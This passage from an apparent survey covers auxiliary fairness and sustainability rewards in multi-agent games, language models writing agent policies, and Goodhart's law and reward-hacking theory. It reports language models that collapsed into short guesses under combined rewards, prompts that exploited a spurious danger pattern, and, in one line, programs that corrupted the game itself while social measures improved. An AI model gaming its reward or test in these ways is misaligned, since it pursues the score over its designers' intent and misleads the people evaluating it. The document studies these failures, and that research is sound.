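The Q-learner is also the only system in the comparison with an auxiliary term. Its reward was half its own game reward and half the group's average, minus a penalty for attacking and, in Cleanup, plus a bonus for cleaning. It still finished Cleanup at −0.16. This is weak evidence about auxiliary terms in general, because the learner trained for only 1,000 episodes and its input was eight hand-made features, far less than the neural networks in earlier experiments had to work with.

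### Cleaning teams and territories

The extra reward in Cleanup may have come from how the programs assign and aim the cleaners. A representative program written when the model saw only the reward lets only four of the ten agents clean. Agent 0 starts when waste covers more than 15% of the river, agent 5 at 20%, agent 1 at 40% and agent 6 at 45%. Each fires its cleaning beam from wherever it is standing. A program written when the model also saw the social measures assigns more agents to cleaning as pollution rises, up to seven. Its cleaners also search nearby positions and directions for the shot that removes the most waste.

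Any reward that the larger team adds comes from coordination, whereas better aim is more like ordinary skill. Each shot loses the agent a point, so a cleaner that clears more waste per shot keeps more reward even if no other agent changes its behavior. Gallego credits both improvements but did not test them separately, for example by giving the four-agent program the better aim.

In Gathering, a program written by a model that saw the social measures divides the map into territories. It searches outward from all the agents at once and assigns each cell to the agent that can reach it soonest. Each agent picks the apples in its own territory, waits beside spots that are about to refill, and never attacks. A program written by a model that saw only reward uses fixed vertical strips and has rules for shooting at neighbours, chasing agents that have taken one hit, and fleeing when hit. The fighting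 wastes steps, but it cannot have reduced reward much in Gemini's runs, which earned almost the same under both kinds of feedback.

### When different mistakes earn the same reward

Gallego attributes the difference between the games to "feedback aliasing", which occurs when two different mistakes produce the same average reward. The reward alone then does not show which correction to make.

Suppose two programs for Cleanup each earn a total of 1,000 points. The first assigns one agent to clean. The river becomes polluted, apples stop growing after 400 steps, and the cleaner finishes with −170 points while the other nine agents finish with 130 each. The second assigns seven agents to clean. Apples grow throughout the episode, but only three agents have time to pick many of them. Those three finish with 800 points each, and the seven cleaners, who pick only an occasional apple, finish with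 −200 each.

| Program | Average reward | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cleaner | 100 | 0.73 | About 200 |
| Seven cleaners | 100 | −1.1 | About 500 |

A low S with fairly high equality suggests that the food ran out for nearly everyone, so the next version needs more cleaners. An S near 500 with very low equality suggests that the food lasted but few agents ate it, so the next version needs fewer cleaners.

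The model's code shows how many agents are assigned to clean, but not whether that is too many. The model could test this by changing the number and comparing the average reward, but that would use one of its three revisions. The social measures should therefore matter less when the model has more revisions, though Gallego's experiments do not vary the number of revisions.

The explanation fits the programs, which differ mainly in how they assign cleaners. It also implies that measures need not be social to be useful. A report of how much waste remained and how many apples went uneaten would separate the two mistakes more directly than E and S do. Without a condition that gives the model such a report, the experiment cannot show whether fairness information helped in particular or whether any additional information would have.

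The definitions may have contributed too. The definition of sustainability refers to whether resources last, so a model could infer that they can run out, and the definition of peace includes a note that using the cleaning beam does not lower the score. Gallego tried to keep information about the game out of the definitions, but a model might write a more cooperative program after reading them even if it never saw the numbers. Showing the definitions without the numbers would test this.

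### Information and targets

Gallego concludes that the social measures helped the model coordinate the agents and did not lead it to over-optimise fairness. A program that over-optimised fairness would have a higher E and a lower U, like the equal but poor groups in earlier experiments. The averages do not fit that pattern. In Cleanup both measures rose, and even Gemini's average equality, at 0.54, was far from perfect.

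The design gave the model little reason to over-optimise fairness, though, because its instruction was to maximise reward. If a revision had made everyone equally poor, the average reward in the same report would have shown the failure. An auxiliary term, by contrast, rewards an agent for equality whatever happens to the task reward. The experiment supports showing the measures as information, but it did not test what would happen if the model had to raise them.

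The model also did not face a social dilemma, because one program controls all ten agents and their average reward rises only with the group's total. If the program leaves the river dirty, nobody else can clean it. Gallego says in the follow-up that sharing the code turns the dilemma into a scheduling problem, and that the resulting cooperation is not an equilibrium among self-interested agents. A better schedule still improves coordination, but the result does not show that social measures would restrain agents whose interests conflict.

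Sharing a policy can by itself protect a resource. *Kant-Q* (2026) tests simple learners rather than language models in the fishery of GovSim, a benchmark for whether language-model agents can sustain a shared resource. When the learners explore together, always trying the same action at once, each one experiences what happens if everybody fishes harder. After this training, groups of 5 and 200 learners both kept the fishery going for the full 12 months, with equality at 1.00 and no over-use.

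One could test a dilemma with language models by having a different model write each agent's program, instructing each model to maximise only its own agent's reward, and then showing it the group's E and S. A model might use these measures to find out how much the others would tolerate. Gallego lists agents that run different code as future work.

A separate adversarial test in Gallego's study found programs that corrupted the game itself while the social measures improved.

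### Making the worst-off agent the target

The follow-up study comes closer to testing a fairness measure as a goal. It adds a second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, as a researcher that edits the prompts, feedback and ready-made functions given to the policy-writing model. The researcher model keeps an edit if the resulting programs score better on new random starts. The score is U in some runs, and in others it is the return of the worst-off agent, a standard associated with the philosopher John Rawls. The table gives averages over two runs of each kind in Cleanup.

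| Policy-writing model | Target | U | E | Worst-off agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | U | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini | Worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet | U | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet | Worst-off agent | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

With Gemini, targeting the worst-off agent instead of U produced near-perfect equality and lowered the total reward by about 1%. When the target was U, the best program always chose its cleaners from the lowest-numbered agents, so the same few fired most of the cleaning shots. When the target was the worst-off agent, the best program changed each agent's role every 50 steps and had three of the ten roles clean, so each agent cleaned for six of the twenty shifts in 1,000 steps. The group did much the same work under both programs.

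Claude Sonnet lost about 18% of the total. Gallego attributes this to the model's greater difficulty turning strategic advice into working code. In one of its two runs, all ten agents cleaned together instead of rotating. They started once waste passed 22% of the river and went back to picking apples when it fell below 8%.

The policy-writing models had help with these schemes from the researcher model. It rewrote the prompt to say that agents must share the burden of cleaning, and in the rotation runs it supplied a template for taking turns. It also added a warning that appeared whenever the worst-off agent finished below zero. The researcher model's own instructions never mentioned rotation, but the choice of target changed what it wrote. It included an explicit fairness mechanism in all four runs that targeted the worst-off agent and in none of the four that targeted U.

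The worst-off agent's return is a safer target than E because lowering the better-off agents' returns does not raise it. The Cleanup run described earlier, in which every agent cleaned and none ate, came from GEPA, a competing method in which a language model rewrites only the prompt. GEPA was also meant to help the worst-off agent, and by that standard the run failed badly despite its perfect E.

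In a smaller test with Gemma 4 26B, a less capable model, targeting the worst-off agent's reward produced more total reward (U = 1.71) than targeting the total itself (U = 0.87). Gallego suggests that fairness forces a weaker model into a useful structure of shared duties. Each target was run only once, so the difference could easily be chance.

### Training language models in social dilemmas

Language models can also be the agents themselves, and training can change how they treat each other. Recent studies have mostly trained them on signals other than equality or sustainability. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes models by reinforcement learning with Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that takes account of the other agents' learning. The models learn the optimal strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents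 with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates what a selfish player and a morally motivated player would choose in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first, then trains GPT-4o to imitate those choices. Because GPT-4o is trained to imitate choices rather than raise a score, it is not under the same pressure to find loopholes.

Of these studies, *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) is the most informative about auxiliary terms. It uses a team reward in a text game where each of two agents must choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and it loses 0.10 points and the chance of a reward of its own by doing so. It can then post a warning. Most of the score depends on both agents choosing correctly, so the designer intends the agents to score highly by each giving up points to get information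 that helps its partner.

Malenfant used GEPA to optimise several models' prompts for this score. With Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, the share of games in which both agents chose correctly rose from 22.2% to 100%. But the agents almost stopped helping each other, and the rate at which they paid for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the training games, the unsafe option always looked the most valuable, and the optimised prompt relied on this pattern. The success rate fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the link between value and danger, and to zero when the least valuable option was the unsafe one.

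This strategy is not degenerate, because the team was better off for as long as the pattern held and saved the cost of the information. But it isn't a coordination gain either, because the cooperation that the game was meant to encourage disappeared while team success rose by 78 percentage points. Only a count of who paid for information could reveal that loss of cooperation.

Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, trains on pairs of games that look identical but have different hidden dangers, so that no visible pattern reveals the answer. It replays each game with and without buying information and credits the purchase only for the difference it makes. Across five models, the resulting agents kept buying information under all three arrangements of the dangers. Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.8 then completed the whole sequence almost perfectly, while three smaller models often failed to use the warnings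 they received.

Some models also helped their partner even when this lowered their own reward. In another experiment, Malenfant fixed the partner's behaviour so that buying information always brought team success, and varied the share of the team reward that went to the buyer. If the information costs k, a selfish agent should buy it only if its share exceeds 0.35 + k. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched between buying and not buying within 0.013 of that threshold on average. Claude Opus 4.8 bought the information in 46% of the cases where it stood to lose by doing so, and Claude Fable 5 in 98%, although both worked out the payoffs correctly. In their written reasons, they sometimes accepted the loss to protect the other agent.

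An independent learner in Harvest starts with no tendency to consider others, so a designer can more easily attribute its restraint to the auxiliary term. A language model may already have that tendency, so a study that adds a fairness reward to language-model agents would need to measure each model's behavior without the reward.

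## Goodhart's law and how to test for it

In several of the experiments above, a group's score on an added measure improved while the group gained nothing. The usual explanation is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), he observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people start using it to control something.

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) use the broader term "proxy failure" in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* and argue that it is a risk in any system that pursues goals. Similar patterns appear in economics, academia, machine learning and ecology. For example, when test scores become a target, teachers may teach to the test, and the scores become a worse measure of the quality of education. When a reward includes an auxiliary term, the designer chooses the proxy and the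 learning algorithm optimizes the agents' behavior for it.

The law gives no reason for the collapse, and the right remedy depends on the reason.

### Four ways a measure can fail

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of failure under Goodhart's law as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can occur in multi-agent games.

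Regressional failure occurs when a measure correlates imperfectly with the goal. Suppose a designer trains fifty groups in Harvest and keeps the one with the highest return in a short test. Suppose also that half of the variance in test scores comes from real differences between groups and half from where apples happened to regrow. If both follow a normal distribution and the winner scored 100 points above average, its real advantage is only about 50 points. The designer can correct for this by discounting the score or testing the winner again.

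*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows when this mild effect becomes severe. It models a measure as the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors produce only a very weak form of the law, but if very large errors are common enough, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. Equality, E, can have such errors when returns are negative, because it becomes enormous when their total is just below zero. A designer who picked the pair of Coins players with the highest E would probably get one whose total return is just below zero.

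Extremal failure occurs when a relationship holds over the ordinary range but breaks down beyond it. In Harvest, a sustainability score (S) of 400 instead of 200 usually means the apples lasted longer, but a score far above 500 means the agents left apples uneaten early on. *Embedded Agency* points out that extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because behaviour changes sharply once optimisation becomes strong enough.

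In causal failure, the measure correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Long answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't improve it. Peace is a similar measure. Agents in Gathering fight more when apples are scarce, so peaceful groups tend to be well fed, but stopping the fighting doesn't make apples grow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam in Harvest, final sustainability was lower.

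Adversarial failure occurs when someone with different aims manipulates the measure. In *The AI Economist*, for example, the planner taxed each period's income separately, so agents alternated between high and low incomes to reduce their average tax rate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes adversarial strategies as unlikely to be within the abilities of the language models it studied, but warns that later systems might be capable of them. In a multi-agent game, much weaker learners can cause this failure because their interests already conflict with the planner's and they can find ways to manipulate the measure by trial and error.

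### How rarely two rewards are safe to exchange

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal definition of when a proxy could go wrong. They compare the proxy with the true reward, a hypothetical score for exactly what the designer wants. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be a policy's expected returns under the two rewards. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

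$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from π to π′ then improves one score and worsens the other. If no such policies exist, raising one return never lowers the other.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

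If the robot can act at random, this proxy fails too. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten has a proxy score of 0.9 and cleans 1.9 rooms on average. A robot that always cleans the attic and never the kitchen has a higher proxy score of 1 but cleans only one room.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. On the set of all policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order, or if one of them gives all policies the same return. Suppose a task reward and an equality reward agree on the best and worst policies, and both returns are scaled from 0 to 100. A third policy scores 30 on task reward and 80 on equality. An agent could also toss a biased coin before each episode, playing the best policy 55% of the time and the worst policy otherwise, for an average of 55 on both. Switching from the third policy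 to this mixture raises task reward and lowers equality, so the pair is hackable. Two such rewards are unhackable only if every policy has the same scaled score under both.

The result still holds if the designer considers only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. It does not hold for a finite list of policies, where safe proxies that differ from the true reward always exist.

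This means that, for one agent with the others held fixed, the sum of task reward and an auxiliary term is hackable with respect to task reward at practically any weight, even a very small one. The exception is a term that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, as potential-based shaping does. If the designer also values equality for its own sake, the true reward includes equality, and the question is whether the term and its weight match that value exactly.

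But a hackable proxy may never cause harm. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. It doesn't account for which policies training is likely to reach or how large the loss is. Their proof also assumes that returns are linear in how often an agent takes each action in each state. This is true of rewards given at each step, but not of E, which is a ratio of totals for a whole episode.

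### Why true reward rises and then falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain why training on a proxy often helps at first and does harm later. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of each frequency times its reward. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space of frequencies, and the frequencies that policies can achieve fill a region with flat faces, called a polytope.

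Training moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the polytope, this also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is below 90°. When the policy reaches a face of the polytope, it can only move along that face, and this new direction may lower the true reward. The direction changes again at each further face, and each change may cause the true reward to fall.

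An invented agent with 3 units of effort shows this in two dimensions. Picking an apple takes 2 units, and earning a point on an auxiliary term takes 1. The designer cares only about apples, but the agent trains on apples plus w times its auxiliary points. When w is 1, the agent starts idle and raises both at the same rate until it has 1 apple and 1 point, which uses all its effort. It can then increase its training reward only by giving up apples, since each one frees enough effort for 2 points. It ends with 3 points and no apples.

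If w is below 0.5, an apple is worth more than the 2 points it displaces, and the agent ends with an average of 1.5 apples. As w rises past 0.5, that average drops abruptly to 0, although the reward formula changes smoothly.

To avoid the fall, the designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If η stands for the list of frequencies and $R_1$ for the proxy's direction within the polytope, training should stop before the next step when

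$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy return}}{\text{distance moved in }\eta} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1\rVert$$

When w is 1, the agent gains 1.41 per unit of distance at first and 0.45 along the edge. The angle between its training reward and the designer's is 45°, which sets the threshold at 1, so training stops at 1 apple, just before the loss. When w is 0.4, the rule again stops the agent when its effort runs out, now at 1.25 apples. Continuing would have been better this time, because the agent would have reached 1.5 apples. The rule has to prevent a loss under every true reward within the angle, including some that value auxiliary points more than the designer does.

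Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated problems with one agent and randomly drawn rewards. The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and in none with it, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Designers choose fairness terms deliberately, so the 19.3% does not estimate how often those terms would cause such a fall.

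The guarantee also doesn't carry over directly to several learners. What one agent can achieve in Harvest depends on what the others do, so the polytope changes shape as they learn. A designer who cannot state the true reward will also find it hard to bound the angle.

### Proxies that correlate with the goal

The definition of Skalse and colleagues rules out nearly every proxy, so *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposed one that allows for reasonable but imperfect measures. Under this definition, a proxy has to correlate with the true reward in the situations that some base policy visits. It is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy.

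In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. Normally, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But cars trained to raise the average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the drivers behind them waited indefinitely. The correlation between speed and journey time had depended on drivers not blocking the ramps.

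Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the gain in true reward. Let c be the correlation, G the gain in proxy return over the base policy, and χ² a measure of how far the new policy's occupancy differs from the base policy's. With gains in standard deviations,

$$\text{gain in true reward} \ge \frac{1}{c}\left(G-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If c is 0.8 and G is 1.5, the formula guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 1.1 standard deviations when χ² is 1, but it guarantees no gain when χ² is 9. The training method therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base policy. In the traffic simulation, the base policy had a true reward of −2.28 thousand, and training on speed without the penalty lowered it to −57.38 thousand. With the best version of the penalty, the true reward was −1.15 thousand, close to the −0.93 thousand from training on the true reward itself.

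This definition fits the problem Demir and colleagues had with unequal agents. When one agent's apples are worth three times another's, a lead in reward correlates much less closely with overharvesting, so the penalty loses most of the justification it has among equal agents.

The penalty is harder to use in a social dilemma, where the designer wants behaviour that selfish agents rarely show. If the base agents in Cleanup never clean, any policy that cleans has an infinite χ², and the formula guarantees nothing. The guarantee is useful only if the base group cooperates at least occasionally.

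Later work reduces the dependence on one fixed proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that its corrected proxy is not hackable in the sense of Laidlaw and colleagues. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the agent for the worst case among all rewards that have an assumed correlation c with the proxy. Relative to the proxy, their penalty for departing from the base policy has 1/c times the weight it has in Laidlaw and colleagues' method, or twice the weight when c is 0.5, though they measure that departure slightly differently. Their agents had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues in every environment they tested. The designer still has to choose a correlation and a base policy.

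### When the added reward is easier to earn

A combined reward can fail even when each part is a reasonable goal. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models with rewards for solving problems correctly and for other goals, such as giving short answers. Many models stopped solving the problems and produced brief guesses. When the two rewards were simply added together, Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, could solve only 22% of problems within four attempts.

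They prove that if a training rule treats the two rewards alike and the auxiliary reward is easier to obtain, their simplified learner ends up pursuing the auxiliary reward, even if it starts out favouring the main task. In the experiments, lowering the auxiliary weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

Suppose a careful answer is correct with probability p and never short, while a guess is always short and never correct. If the reward is 1 for correctness and w for brevity, guessing has the higher expected reward when w is greater than p. A weight of 0.2 therefore favours careful answers from a model that solves 30% of the problems, but guesses from one that solves 10%. Even a good model has some problems it almost never solves, and on those a very small weight is enough to favour guessing.

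Agents in a shared-resource game can earn a reward for equality from the start by doing nothing, but they need long training to learn to take turns at cleaning. This is a reason to teach agents to collect reward before teaching them to share it, as Zimmer and colleagues did.

To address this, Li and colleagues give the auxiliary reward only when the model has also succeeded at the main task. With this rule, Qwen3-4B solved 58% of problems within four attempts, and its answers were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. A designer could similarly reward agents for equality only in episodes where the group collects more than selfish agents do. Agents would then get no bonus for being equally poor, but they might take a long time to discover a bonus that they rarely receive early in training.

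### A restraint or one more target

These results bear on a broader disagreement about auxiliary reward terms. One view is that a second objective limits how far agents can exploit the first. For example, stripping an orchard yields many apples quickly but leaves no stock, so rewarding both the harvest and the remaining stock makes stripping less attractive. The opposing view is that the second objective is another proxy for agents to exploit.

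If the term is a restraint, raising its weight from zero should at first improve total task reward, along with other signs of a healthy group that are not in the reward. If it is one more target, raising the weight should increase the auxiliary score while task reward stays level or falls. At very large weights both views predict low task reward, because it hardly counts in training, so they can be distinguished only at small and moderate weights.

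In the lake model, the group's size determines which view is right. The table shows the equilibrium when each agent receives the full stock reward.

| Stock reward per fish | Stock, ten agents | Total harvest, ten agents | Harvest, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| 0.2 | 55 | 9.9 | 7.5 |
| 0.3 | 77 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

A single agent has no reason to overfish, so the term only reduces its harvest. With ten agents, the term restrains overfishing up to a weight of 0.18 and reduces the harvest above that. The stock rises with every increase in weight in the table, so a designer who watched only the stock could not tell the weights that help from those that harm.

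In *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023), agents learn how much of each other's rewards or losses to take on, so as to improve a group objective that the designer sets. In a small traffic network, groups trained to reduce both total commuting time and inequality ended with shorter commutes than groups trained to reduce commuting time alone. This result doesn't support the restraint view, though it seems to, because commuting time was the exact quantity being compared, which left no gap between proxy and goal to exploit. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the inequality term helped the learning settle on the best solution, which an auxiliary term can evidently do without restraining any misbehaviour.

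### Failures that only look like Goodhart's law

The same network can produce a bad outcome even though the measure, journey time, is exactly what each driver wants to reduce. In this example of Braess's paradox, four drivers can take either of two routes, and each route has one road where every additional car adds ten minutes. When two drivers take each route, every journey takes 65 minutes. A new shortcut then connects the two congestible roads. The first driver to use it arrives in 50 minutes, so the others follow, and all four journeys then take 80 minutes. No driver can shorten their journey by changing route if the others stay put.

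This is an equilibrium problem, where the measure is sound but the agents settle on a bad outcome. In a learning failure, an agent could earn a higher training reward but has not learned how. In a proxy failure, the training reward gives agents no reason to prefer the outcome the designer wants.

If one agent could raise its own training reward by changing its policy while the others keep theirs, learning has failed. If no agent could, but the outcome the designer wanted would give every agent a higher training reward, the agents have an equilibrium problem. If neither is true, the proxy is at fault. The table applies these tests to the failures described earlier.

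| Behaviour | Could one agent gain alone? | Would the wanted outcome pay every agent more? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-reward agents in Harvest stop moving | Yes, by eating | Not needed | Learning failure |
| Low-reward agents attack richer ones | Probably not | Probably not | Proxy failure |
| Everyone stops fishing at a stock reward of 0.4 | No | No | Proxy failure |
| Two inequity-averse players defect | No | Yes, 3 instead of 1 | Equilibrium problem |
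| Two agents trained only on equality defect | No | No, 1 either way | Proxy failure |

The last two rows describe the same behaviour with different causes. Inequity-averse players still receive their task reward, so both would prefer mutual cooperation if they could switch together. Tennant and colleagues' equality agents receive the same reward for mutual cooperation as for their current outcome, so they have no incentive to switch.

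The attacks are the least certain case of Goodhart's law. The social value orientation term rewards them, which suggests that the proxy causes them, but agents without that term also used their beams, so some of the fighting comes from the game itself. Calling the unfished lake a failure also assumes that the designer wanted fish mainly to catch them, and someone running a nature reserve might be satisfied with it.

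For the first question, a designer can freeze all agents but one and train a new agent in its place. If the new agent receives more reward than the one it replaced, the old agent had not learned its best response. If it doesn't, the test is inconclusive, because the new agent may also have failed to learn the best response. For the second question, the designer can write a simple program for the wanted behaviour, such as taking turns at cleaning, and calculate the full training reward each agent would receive.

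The remedy depends on the cause. Inactive agents may need to see the scores that determine their penalties. Players stuck in mutual defection may need reward sharing, or a starting policy that already cooperates. If the problem is the proxy, better learning will probably make the outcome worse, so the designer has to change the term or its weight.

### Testing an auxiliary term

The basic test is to train groups with a range of weights on the fairness or sustainability term, from zero to a value at which the term dominates, using several random seeds for each weight. The groups at zero should get as much tuning as the others, or the effects of extra tuning will be credited to the term. Results should cover all of training, since a fall may come late. The designer should repeat the sweep when the group or the learners change, because the best weight may change too.

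The report should give the task reward without the auxiliary term, and the worst-off agent's return, at every weight. The full training reward can't be compared across weights because its definition changes with the weight. If task reward peaks at a moderate weight, the term is probably useful up to that point. If the auxiliary score rises while task reward falls from the start, the term is probably only giving the agents a score to optimize.

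The designer should keep at least one measure out of training, choose it in advance, and not use it to pick the weight. It should be a measure that the suspected exploit would lower. For a stock reward, the harvest of the worst-off agent is a better choice than S, because it would fall if agents stopped eating, whereas S can rise. One held-out measure may not identify the problem, since different mistakes can produce the same score, as in the feedback aliasing that Gallego describes.

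The designer then has to look at what the agents do. In Cleanup this means counting who cleans and how often, and in Harvest it means recording who hits whom, which Demir and colleagues did not report. Averages can also hide rare but serious episodes. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, search for these in teams that have already finished training. They measure fairness by Jain's index, which for N agents with total rewards $x_1$ to $x_N$ is

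$$\frac{(x_1+\dots+x_N)^2}{N\,(x_1^2+\dots+x_N^2)}$$

The index is 1 when all agents receive the same return and 1/N when one agent receives everything. Unlike E, it stays within this range when all returns are negative. For returns of −1 and −3, it is 0.8, whereas E is 1.25. An episode counts as a failure if the index is at or below a chosen threshold.

FairTest begins with random episodes of the trained team and repeatedly combines and alters the most promising ones. A separate model predicts which candidates are likely to be unfair, and the search also favours episodes where the agents' choice of action is uncertain. With 18,000 episodes per run, FairTest found on average 221% more failures than the best competing method across three games and two learning algorithms. Wang and Xie point out that a fairness term affects only the situations that agents meet in training, so unfair episodes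 can remain elsewhere.

Because the search targets failures, the number it finds does not estimate how often they happen. A single unfair episode may also be harmless if another agent benefits in the next one. The index is perfect even when all agents are equally poor, so FairTest in its current form would miss many degenerate strategies. A designer could adapt the search to find episodes with a high auxiliary score and a low task reward.

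Finally, agents should be tested with partners they did not meet in training. Melting Pot, a collection of test games from DeepMind, does this by mixing trained agents with ready-made ones. Kwon and colleagues used Melting Pot's version of Cleanup with seven agents. Prosocial training, in which every agent is rewarded for the group's total reward, led to a high total, but two or three agents cleaned constantly while the others ate.

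Kwon and colleagues then trained agents on an objective that added equality to the group's total. These agents collected about as much as the prosocial ones and shared it far more equally. Agents trained for equality alone shared evenly too, but harvested little.

In the test scenarios, the unfamiliar partners included free riders, altruists and agents that took turns. The score counted only the reward from the game, not equality. The agents trained on total reward and equality had the highest average score. They even beat agents trained directly in the test scenarios, whose scores were meant to show the best achievable result. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the agents trained on total reward and equality did best because they had learned to take turns. An agent that has practised both cleaning and eating can do whichever its new partners neglect, so it doesn't depend on them to clean as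 an agent that has only eaten would.

This is good evidence that an equality term can improve performance on the original goal, although it comes from one game with three seeds. The equality term may again have helped by making learning easier. When Kwon and colleagues used the same reward-sharing method with the total as its only objective, the agents harvested inefficiently.

Changing the agents' abilities is a separate test from changing their partners, because new partners may have the same abilities as the old ones. Demir and colleagues' equality penalties worked in ordinary Harvest but failed when some agents earned more per apple. A designer can run the same test by changing the value of an apple or the width of a beam for half the group, keeping the weight fixed, and reporting each half's results separately.
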